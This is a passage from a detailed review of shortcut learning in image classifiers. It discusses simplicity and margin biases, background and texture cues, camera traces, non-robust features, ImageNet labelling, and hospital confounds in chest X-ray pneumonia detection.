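A feature that is right 90 per cent of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85 per cent of the time has a μ of 1.04. According to the formula, the less reliable feature needs only about 24 per cent more amplification to have more influence. Without the non-linear step, amplification makes no difference. The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size, which is one reason to look at the experiments too.

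In images, making a feature cover more pixels has a similar effect to amplifying it. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network relied on the circle too much, even if its colour was less reliable than the square's. This could help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

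In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images in which several cues always agreed, so that each predicted the label equally well. They then tested the networks on images in which the cues pointed to different labels. In generated pictures of simple shapes, the networks strongly favoured colour. In photographs of faces, they tended to rely most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The researchers attributed this to skin colour, but none of the three cues fully explained the networks' answers, so the networks may also have used a cue that nobody had labelled.

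The order of preference was much the same for a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them. Scimeca and colleagues also found that far more parameter settings produce a rule based on a preferred cue than a rule based on the other cues. These settings tend to lie in flat regions, where small changes in the parameters barely affect the loss. Training that starts from random parameters is therefore more likely to arrive at one of them. Like Marty and colleagues, they explain the pattern by description length, arguing that rules with short descriptions take up more of the space of possible parameters.

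### The pull towards large margins

The loss function has an inductive bias too. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and the classifier gives each example a score whose sign is its answer. The margin is the label multiplied by the score, so it is positive when the answer is right. Cross-entropy loss is then

loss = ln(1 + e^(−margin))

The loss gets smaller as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training can keep lowering it by making the scores larger, even after the classifier gets every training example right. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of its inputs. As training continues, the proportions between its weights gradually approach those of the smallest set of weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

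*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed how this can favour a shortcut over a perfect feature. Each example has 300 inputs. The first is the shortcut, which is either +10 or −10 and has the same sign as the label 90 per cent of the time. The second always equals the label, and the other 298 are random noise.

The classifier needs a weight of 1 on the second input to get a margin of 1. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut is enough for the examples where the shortcut is right. The classifier can get the exceptions right by memorising their random noise. Puli and colleagues proved that the smallest-weight solution relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if there are few enough exceptions, enough noise inputs and a large enough difference in scale.

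They trained such a classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on new ones in which the shortcut was wrong 90 per cent of the time. It got every training example right but scored below 40 per cent on the test, even after 50,000 passes through the data. A classifier that used only the second input would have scored 100 per cent. The trained classifier had only 300 weights for its 1,000 examples, so excess parameters did not cause the failure.

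Shah and colleagues' measure rates the first two inputs as equally simple because each needs only one straight piece. Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias describes the early part of training but does not explain why networks fail to learn the better feature later. If large margins are part of the reason, a loss that discourages them should help, and Puli and colleagues tried four such losses. Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent with ordinary training to between 75.9 and 80.5 per cent on Waterbirds, and from 72.8 per cent to between 79.4 and 82.8 per cent on recognising blond hair. These are averages of only two runs, and other causes may explain the remaining errors.

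By contrast, Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear classifiers, probably because they used different data. In their examples, even the intended feature was sometimes wrong, and there were no noise inputs that a linear classifier could use to memorise exceptions.

Shah and colleagues concluded that networks learn a simple rule even when its margin is small. This also appears to conflict with Puli and colleagues, but the two groups define "margin" differently. Shah and colleagues mean how far one would have to change an input to change the network's answer. A network that used all 50 coordinates would have a larger margin in this sense. Puli and colleagues mean the size of the score compared with the size of the weights.

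Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, studied an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, trained on data in which one feature separates the classes with a single cut and the others need more. Under certain technical conditions, they proved that the solution with the largest score margin uses only the single-cut feature, and that training reaches this solution if it converges. In this setting, training's tendency towards large margins is therefore a cause of simplicity bias.

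### Does the type of network matter?

In Geirhos and colleagues' experiment with stars and moons, the fully connected network learned to use location and the convolutional one did not. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) compared types of network more widely in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, a two-page AAAI conference abstract. They added a white patch of 4 × 4 pixels to each training image, placed so that its position gave away the image's class, and measured how much accuracy the networks lost on images without the patch.

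On all four datasets, convolutional networks lost the least, fully connected networks lost more, and vision transformers given the position of each part of the image lost the most. According to the abstract, transformers without this information rely almost completely on the shortcut, but in the results section they are close to the convolutional networks.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found a different order. In one test, they blended a small MNIST digit into the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs and matched it to the photograph's class in nearly all the training images. In another, they used Waterbirds with a similarly strong link between bird and background. The table gives the percentage of errors on test images without the link, first for networks trained without it and then for networks trained with it:

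| Network | Corner digit | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T (recent convolutional network) | 1.9 → 11.6 | 0.8 → 10.9 |
| DeiT-Ti (vision transformer) | 3.4 → 17.5 | 2.0 → 19.9 |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional network) | 4.3 → 25.3 | 2.1 → 18.2 |
| VGG-11 (older convolutional network) | 7.2 → 52.4 | 2.5 → 25.3 |

The transformer did better than two of the three convolutional networks on the corner digit and one of them on Waterbirds. In a third test, on photographs of celebrities, the shortcut left all four networks with error rates of about 20 per cent.

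Differences between the shortcuts may explain much of the disagreement. A network can recognise a handwritten digit by its shape, but a white patch looks the same wherever it is, so the network has to use the patch's position, which is difficult for many convolutional networks. Tsoy and Konstantinov also started from networks already trained on ImageNet, which may have made the intended features easier to use. Choosing a type of network based on either ranking would be unwise without testing it on the shortcut in question.

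The evidence on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, is also mixed. Suhail and colleagues found that higher rates increased reliance on the white patch, and suggest that fast training settles on whatever is easiest to learn. But in Puli and colleagues' experiments on hair colour, raising the learning rate and strengthening weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step, improved worst-group accuracy by about 20 points. They think the combination made training too unstable for the margins to keep growing.

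### When and where the shortcut is learned

Tsoy and Konstantinov also examined which layers were responsible. They divided each network into six blocks and trained two copies side by side, one on images with the shortcut and one on images without it. The copies shared some of their blocks, which let the researchers see how the errors changed when only part of a network learned from images with the shortcut.

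The networks picked up the shortcut over several blocks, mostly the middle ones, and which blocks contributed most depended on the network and the task. The transformer picked up the corner digit mainly in its second and third blocks, whereas all four networks picked up the link between gender and hair colour mainly in their fifth.

When the researchers trained only the last layer on images without the shortcut and the rest of the network on images with it, 67 to 88 per cent of the added errors disappeared, depending on the network and dataset. The earlier layers must still have carried much of the information needed for the intended rule, but the last layer had learned to give it too little weight.

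Networks often learn the shortcut first, as Sagawa and colleagues' results on Waterbirds suggest. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, offer an explanation of when a network gives up a shortcut during training. They assume that a shortcut rule needs larger parameters than the intended rule. Weight decay would then slowly push the network from the first to the second, after a delay proportional to

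(1 / (learning rate × weight decay)) × ln(V_shortcut / V_intended)

where V is the sum of the squared parameters under each rule. Too little weight decay would leave the shortcut in place, and too much would stop the network from learning at all.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured borders. When the border colour matched the class 50 per cent of the time, a small convolutional network scored 78.2 per cent on photographs without borders. When it matched 95 per cent of the time, the network scored 58.5 per cent, and when it always matched, the network scored 10.2 per cent, about what guessing among ten classes would give. These results fit the theory, but they would also fit any account in which better shortcuts are harder to unlearn.

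The more specific predictions were less accurate. The delay did not vary with weight decay as the formula predicts. In the small network, accuracy on photographs without borders was 58 to 69 per cent with weak weight decay, but only 55 to 58 per cent with the intermediate levels that were predicted to work best. Intermediate weight decay worked best in ResNet-18, but two versions of that network whose parameters shrank by almost the same proportion scored 78.1 and 50.5 per cent, so shrinking parameters are not a reliable sign that a network has dropped the shortcut. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed below 10 per cent at every level of weight decay.

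Truong and Truong's central assumption is also doubtful. They define the shortcut solution as the one with larger parameters, but elsewhere in the paper they describe it as the one with smaller parameters. In Puli and colleagues' example, training favors the shortcut rule because it needs smaller weights. Truong and Truong's formula is better treated as a proposal than as an established account of when networks abandon shortcuts.

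### From toy data to photographs

Most of these experiments use data that the researchers built so that they would know every feature in advance. Shah and colleagues conjecture that their findings extend to ordinary images, and Marty and colleagues have not tested their thresholds on photographs. Two of the other studies use data closer to real images.

Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99 per cent of the time and the background's reliability varied. As the background became more reliable, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. The researchers then made the background less available by enlarging the bird, blanking out patches of the background or removing its colour, and each change improved accuracy on these images. Similar changes also affected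 networks already trained on ImageNet. Although Waterbirds images are composites, this is good evidence that availability matters outside toy data.

Morwani and colleagues looked for simplicity bias in a small network that classified Waterbirds images using 2,048 numbers computed by a pretrained ResNet-50. They found three directions in this space that nearly determined the network's output. When they kept an image's values along those three directions and took everything else from another image, accuracy fell only from 91.9 to 91.5 per cent. When they instead replaced only the values along those directions, accuracy fell to 62.5 per cent. A second network, trained without the three directions, could still classify the birds accurately, so the first had left much useful information unused. The test does not show whether the three directions represent the bird, the background or a mixture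 of both.

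## What have classifiers of everyday photographs been found to rely on?

The shortcut in Waterbirds was known from the start because the backgrounds were pasted in deliberately. Nobody plans the shortcuts in ordinary photographs, so researchers have to find them by changing one thing about the pictures and checking whether the classifier's answers change.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow in a pasture, "cow" was among the service's most confident labels. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow".

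The main experiment in "Recognition in Terra Incognita" used pictures from twenty camera traps in the American Southwest. A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes a picture when something moves in front of it. Every picture from one trap has nearly the same background, and some species visit some traps far more than others, so the background is a clue to the species. The researchers trained a network on pictures from ten of the traps, then tested it on pictures taken by the same ten on other days and on pictures from nine traps not used in training. It misclassified about 19 per cent of the pictures from the familiar traps and 41 per cent of those from the new ones.

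Cropping each picture to the animal, which removes most of the background, lowered the error rates to about 8 per cent at familiar locations and 20 per cent at new ones. This halved the errors at new locations, so the background was probably part of the trouble. But the error rate there was still more than double the rate at familiar locations. A new location also brings different lighting, a different camera angle and a different mix of species, and this experiment cannot separate their effects.

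Moving to another region is harder still. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, reported that accuracy can collapse there, partly because the backgrounds are new and partly because some species were missing from the training images. The missing species are not a shortcut problem, since no classifier can give a label that isn't on its list. They proposed using a general animal detector to find the animal, then training a classifier on a small set of local pictures. *WildIng* (2026) tests a method meant to stay accurate when the region changes. It uses pictures from the Serengeti and from the same American traps, where poor light at night, motion blur and animals very close to the lens add to the difficulty.

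In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) separated backgrounds from objects more directly. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, fish and vehicle, and cut the objects out of the photographs. They could then test networks on backgrounds alone, objects alone, and objects pasted onto backgrounds from other photographs.

Networks could often name the class from the background alone, with accuracy well above the 11 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers also compared objects pasted onto new backgrounds from their own class with objects pasted onto backgrounds from a random class. Both kinds of picture involve the same cutting and pasting, so any difference in accuracy comes from what the background shows. Networks did worse with the random backgrounds. When the researchers searched for the most misleading background for each object,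 they could make a network misclassify up to 87.5 per cent of the objects it otherwise classified correctly. This is a worst case, so it gives little indication of how often an ordinary photograph would mislead a network.

More accurate networks tended to depend less on the background, even though ordinary training does nothing to discourage using it. This is consistent with the figures for Waterbirds, where the background alone could not predict every label correctly.

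Other shortcuts of this kind are objects or marks that often appear with the labelled thing. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) note in *Invisible Shortcuts* that freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on the side, and that pictures of cardboard boxes in LAION, another large collection, often carry watermarks. Networks trained on such collections may give the label when only the graffiti or the watermark is there.

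### Texture or shape?

Besides the background, a classifier can rely on different features of the object itself. The longest-running argument about image classifiers is over whether they recognise a cat, for example, by its outline or by its fur.

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, started from a result about networks that classify an image by adding up evidence from small patches. These networks process each patch separately, so they cannot use the way the parts of an object fit together. One of them, using patches about 33 pixels across, still had the correct ImageNet label among its top five answers 87.6 per cent of the time. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues concluded that a network could, in principle, do the ImageNet task by texture alone.

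To find out what ordinary networks do, researchers made pictures in which the shape and texture came from different objects. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes some of these pictures, including a cat with the cracked grey skin of an elephant and an aeroplane filled with overlapping clock faces. People and networks then assigned each picture to one of 16 everyday categories.

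Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, compared with 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50 and between 17 and 43 per cent for three other convolutional networks. The researchers then repainted all the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. The preference for texture therefore depended on the training images and not only on the network's design.

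Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, challenged both the test and the conclusion. They made three complaints about the pictures and the procedure:

- The "texture" usually contained more than texture. A chair texture still had recognisable bits of chair in it, along with the chair's colours.
- Style transfer put the texture over the whole picture, background included, while the shape appeared only once. A network that adds up evidence from all over the picture would get far more evidence for the texture.
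- People answered by clicking on small icons that were themselves silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

A more basic objection is that a test that forces a choice between two conflicting cues shows which one a network follows, but not how much it needs either in a normal photograph. The network may follow a cue just because it is the more prominent one.

Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They cut pictures into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares, using nine squares to break up the overall outline and 36 to break up the parts as well. To reduce texture they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and to remove colour they turned the pictures grey. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of written names instead of icons. The table shows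 the percentage of its original accuracy that each kept:

| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (recent convolutional) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
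| DeiT (vision transformer) | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |

Smoothing the texture in images reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth, but cutting the images into 36 squares and shuffling them reduced it by nearly three quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, and that this had been mistaken for reliance on texture in the older test.

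The treatments were not equally strong, which weakens the comparison between columns. In the researchers' own checks, smoothing left about 52 per cent of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left only about 18 per cent of the shape. A filter that removed more texture might have lowered accuracy more. Shuffling also creates hard edges between squares that no natural photograph has. Most of the 800 test pictures were ones that a trained ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, so they were easy for that kind of network. A further test supports the researchers' interpretation, though. When they removed two kinds of information at once, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

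Comparisons within a column are safer, and they show that training made a large difference. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, yet with 36 shuffled squares one kept 28 per cent of its accuracy and the other 62 per cent. That counts against a position paper by Kayyam (2026). *CNNs Don't See Shape* argues that the texture bias of purely feed-forward convolutional networks comes from their architecture and that more data or augmentation will not remove it. But EfficientNet did badly despite modern training, so the design matters too. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended much more on texture, which makes sense when the labels are things like fields and residential areas.

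Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) describes a larger comparison that Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. They tested people and more than 200 networks of many designs on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some were black silhouettes. Others showed a texture, such as fur, with no recognisable outline. A third kind was filled with many small copies of an object, which kept its details but not its usual outline. No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and people consistently did better than the networks when only the silhouette was left.

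The three studies are more consistent than their titles suggest. Silhouettes lack texture, but they also lack the eyes, wheels and handles inside the outline, so a network that relied on texture and one that relied on local parts would both do badly on them. The *iScience* result therefore doesn't settle what the networks use instead of the outline. All three studies support the view that classifiers depend more than people do on small-scale information and less on the shape of the whole object, but they don't establish that networks trained on ImageNet rely only on texture.

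*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (*PLOS ONE*, May 2026) reported similar results after testing five leading networks on pictures with conflicting shape and texture cues. When the only shape information was the outer contour, the networks gave the correct shape 35 per cent of the time and the correct texture 27 per cent. They slightly preferred shape but were poor at identifying it. People got the shape right 87 per cent of the time, but the researchers had told them which cue to report, so their score measures ability, not preference.

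*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested people and models on objects whose outlines had been broken into disconnected fragments. The fifty people remained highly accurate, while most of the more than a thousand models scored close to chance. The models that did better were trained on billions of images.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests shape recognition without setting the two cues against each other. It uses pairs of pictures built from the same pieces in different arrangements, so that one shows, say, a wolf and the other an elephant. A network gets credit only if it recognises both. Because the pieces are identical, local detail can't distinguish the two pictures, and a network that looks only at small patches scores at chance. Scores varied widely among 86 models, so any single claim about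 what neural networks in general use is hard to defend.

Whether texture is a shortcut depends on the images the classifier has to handle. A classifier that sorts only holiday photographs can safely recognize cats by the texture of their fur, but fur is not a safe guide if the classifier also has to deal with drawings, statues or fog.

### Traces of the camera

Some shortcuts come from how a photograph was taken or processed rather than from what it shows. Saving a photograph as a JPEG discards fine detail to make the file smaller. The amount discarded depends on a quality setting, and colour is often stored more coarsely than brightness. Sharpening, resizing, the lens and the sensor also leave traces in the pixel values. People rarely notice these traces, but *Processing and Acquisition Traces in Visual Encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) showed that widely used networks register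 them and that they can alter the networks' answers.

Stojnić and colleagues then asked where this sensitivity comes from. They hypothesize that people photograph and process different subjects differently. Among about 40 million pictures with camera records from the LAION collection, football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds had different exposure times from pictures of kitchens. A trace of the lens or the exposure is therefore a clue to the subject, and may be easier to compute than the shape of a bird.

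In ImageNet, the link between JPEG settings and labels is weak. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), it is 0.047 in the usual 1,000-class version and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression, but the two versions differ in many other ways, so Stojnić and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment.

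They defined 22 JPEG settings and assigned one at random to each ImageNet class. Then they recompressed the whole training set, giving each image its class's setting with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise. At 0 per cent, compression was unrelated to the label, and at 100 per cent, every image in a class had the same setting. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the training set.

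To see whether compression affected the answers, they classified each test picture by finding the most similar training pictures. In one run, all the training pictures of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test picture, and those of the other classes had a different one. In another run, the wrong classes shared the test picture's setting instead. If the network ignored compression, accuracy would be the same in both runs. The difference in accuracy grew as the link between JPEG setting and class in the training data got stronger.

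Accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test pictures barely changed when the link between compression and class was weak, but fell clearly when it was strong. Accuracy rose on test pictures compressed in the same way as the training set, so a builder who tested only on those would have thought the classifier was getting better.

Networks trained with a strong link between JPEG settings and labels also became better at detecting resizing, camera make and aperture, although the researchers had not designed the training to do this. The networks had apparently learned to pick up fine pixel-level traces in general. These traces were detectable after two of ResNet-50's five blocks. They faded in the deeper blocks of a network trained on the original ImageNet, but kept getting clearer in one trained with the strong link.

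ImageNet's own association is much weaker than the artificial ones that did harm, so compression probably does little to reduce an ordinary ImageNet classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs. It may matter more for other kinds of picture. Stojnić and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey, which made it less sensitive to camera traces. Its accuracy rose from 34.5 to 37.7 per cent on artistic versions of ImageNet objects and from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent on sketches. However, this training also makes a network rely less on colour and fine texture, so the gains may not be due only to its lower sensitivity to camera traces.

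The same traces are useful for distinguishing real photographs from pictures made by image generators. Networks that were more sensitive to compression were better at this task.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Camera traces have a known source, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) presents evidence of useful patterns that nobody has been able to name.

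Ilyas and colleagues began with adversarial examples, which are images altered by tiny, calculated changes that make a network misclassify them. An altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but the network assigns it a different label with high confidence. They suspected that the alteration adds something that is in fact associated with that label in the training data, whereas many researchers had treated the error as a malfunction.

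Their test had five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the small photographs in CIFAR-10.
2. Take each training image and choose a new label for it. Alter the pixels slightly until the network gives the new label.
3. Replace the correct label with the new one. The collection now appears to be full of mistakes, such as obvious dogs labelled "frog".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
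5. Test it on normal, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

In one version, the researchers chose each new label at random, so it matched what a person would see in the image only by chance. The new network still classified 63.3 per cent of normal photographs correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

The other version is more convincing. It gave every class the label of the next one on the list, so all the dogs were labelled "frog" and all the frogs "horse". A network that learned from what people see would have learned to call dogs frogs and got every normal photograph wrong. The new network got 43.7 per cent of them right.

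The network could only have learned to call frogs "frog" from the faint pattern that the alteration had added to the pictures of dogs. For that pattern to help it classify normal photographs, the pattern must already appear in normal photographs of frogs, and more often than in pictures of other things. The original CIFAR-10 labels can therefore be predicted in at least two ways, from what people see and from patterns they don't see. Using either one lowers the cross-entropy loss, so a network that uses the invisible patterns can match the training labels in a way that no designer intended.

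Ilyas and colleagues make this precise for a task with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature f is a number computed from an image x. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if it still does so after an opponent has made the worst change δ from a set of small permitted changes:

average of the smallest y × f(x + δ) > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. In an invented example, an image has 1,000 pixels, each equal to 0.1 times the label (+1 or −1) plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel is a weak predictor of the label. The average of all 1,000 is a useful feature, because the noise mostly cancels out and the average has the same sign as the label about 99.9 per cent of the time. But shifting every pixel by 0.2 against the label, only a fifth of the noise's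 standard deviation, gives the average the wrong sign about 99.9 per cent of the time.

Other researchers have narrowed the claim. In a published discussion of the paper, Gabriel Goh found that some visible information had leaked into the version with random labels, though this could not explain the results from the version with shifted labels. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful, so not all adversarial examples contain useful patterns. Ang Li, Yifei Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the invisible patterns were much less useful to networks trained without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of pictures. Features that people recognise carried over better between kinds of training. The invisible patterns do predict labels, but their usefulness may depend on training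 with labels.

If the patterns predict the label in new images, it seems wrong to dismiss them as noise. They might be real features of the world that people don't see, in which case ignoring them would discard knowledge. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) proposes a further possibility, that some of them may be artefacts, produced when real patterns in the data interact with the way a network processes them.

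Lens flare is a familiar artefact that can add a bright ring to a photograph when there is none in the scene. The ring depends on where the sun is, so someone who understands lenses can use it to work out the sun's position. Without that knowledge, a viewer may report a strange object in the sky. Buckner thinks that discarding the invisible patterns loses useful information, but that trusting them without knowing where they come from is dangerous.

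Accuracy on held-out images can't show whether a pattern is a real feature or an artefact, since an artefact would pass that test too. It would help to test the pattern with another camera, another collection or another type of network, and the results of Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that many such patterns would do poorly with another type of network. Even a real feature can be unwanted. If a designer needs a classifier to agree with people when someone tampers with the image, the classifier can't rely on patterns that people don't see.

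### What ImageNet's labels ask

ImageNet's intended rule is less clear than labelling a picture of a dog "dog", because of how people collected the labels.

Jia Deng and colleagues, who introduced ImageNet in 2009, took its classes from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. They searched for each class's names on image search engines, in English and several other languages, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. Workers saw a definition and a set of candidate pictures, and were told to mark the pictures that contained the object, even if other things were in them. The researchers added a picture to the class if enough workers agreed.

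The workers only confirmed or rejected the label that the search had suggested. Nobody asked them what the picture mainly showed, or which of the 1,000 labels fitted it best. But a classifier trained on ImageNet must choose one label from the full list, and the usual test counts any label other than the one assigned to the image as wrong.

Desks, monitors and keyboards are all ImageNet classes, so any of the three labels would be true of a photograph of a desk with a monitor and a keyboard on it. Suppose that half of such photographs came from searches for desks, 30 per cent from searches for monitors and 20 per cent from searches for keyboards. A classifier that couldn't tell which search had produced a picture would minimise its loss by giving the three labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its top answer would always be "desk", which would be counted as wrong for half the pictures,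 although it was true of all of them. To do better, the classifier would have to find clues to the search, perhaps the framing or the plain background of a shop's catalogue, even though these don't indicate what is on the desk.

For *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had new workers list the objects in each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures and choose the main one. About a fifth of the pictures contained objects from more than one ImageNet class, and the official label often named a different object from the one the workers chose. Workers also frequently accepted alternative labels when asked the same yes-or-no question used in the original collection.

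Networks were less accurate on pictures with several objects, but they still picked the official label more often than if they had named one of the objects at random. This is partly because the official label often names the main object. In some classes, though, networks favoured the official label even when people thought something else was the main object, which suggests that the networks had learned patterns specific to the dataset.

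Some progress on ImageNet is hard to interpret. In *Are We Done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for the test pictures and allowed a picture to have several. Recent improvements were smaller when measured against the new labels than against the original ones. The best networks also matched the new labels more often than the original labels did, so when one of these networks disagreed with an original label, the label could no longer be assumed correct.

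## What have medical image classifiers been found to rely on?

ImageNet's labels came from people who had looked at the pictures. In many large medical collections, a computer program assigned the labels by searching doctors' written reports, and the images came from hospitals with different machines, patients and practices. But hospitals record where, when and how they took each image, and doctors can review the cases a classifier got wrong. Researchers have therefore been able to trace what a medical classifier learned to rely on more closely than they can for most photographs.

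Most of these studies score a classifier by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was the label on 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 1.2 per cent of those from NIH and 1.0 per cent from Indiana.

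A network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays together had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861.

This rule does so well because, in the paper's joint test set, about 92 per cent of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80 per cent of the other X-rays came from NIH. If we pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without at random, the rule ranks them correctly in 0.92 × 0.80, or 74 per cent, of pairs and wrongly in 0.08 × 0.20, or 2 per cent. In the other 24 per cent or so, both X-rays come from the same hospital and tie. Counting each tie as half correct gives a score of 0.86.

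Within a single hospital, the jointly trained network did much less well, with an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on NIH patients. Networks trained on each hospital alone scored 0.802 and 0.750. Most of the apparent gain from pooling the data therefore came from comparing patients at different hospitals, which doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai, whose patients are all at the same hospital. The network's AUC of 0.815 in Indiana was no lower than its AUCs within each hospital, so it may have detected pneumonia from the lungs about as well there as anywhere else. The Indiana estimate is rough, though, because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

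The network could use the hospital only if it could recognise it from the X-ray. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because most parts of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify it.

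The researchers also varied how much the hospital revealed about the disease. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent while changing how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
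| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks that scored best on images from the hospitals they were trained on scored worst on images from Indiana. When disease rates differ between the training hospitals, the failure is built into the training data, as in Colored MNIST, because knowing which hospital an image came from helps predict its label.

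Training and using a classifier at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a mistake in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one set of images was stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1 per cent, than in the emergency department, at 32.8 per cent. The researchers noticed the difference between the machines only when they looked through the images by hand.

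### What the label stands for

Even a classifier that ignored the hospital would have learned something other than whether the patient had pneumonia. The NIH labels came from a program that applied handwritten rules to radiologists' reports. For Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a second program to label the rest. This program counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sources. The researchers think this may explain part of the difference between 34.2 and 1.2 per cent, along with the many Mount Sinai patients who were too ill to travel to the radiology department.

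For a case of pneumonia to be labelled correctly, the X-ray has to show it, the radiologist has to mention it and the program has to recognise the wording. Diagnosing pneumonia also depends on symptoms, which aren't in the image. The label is therefore a proxy for the disease, and a classifier that predicted it perfectly would reproduce the radiologists' habits and the program's mistakes. Those habits and mistakes would be scored as correct on test data from the same distribution.

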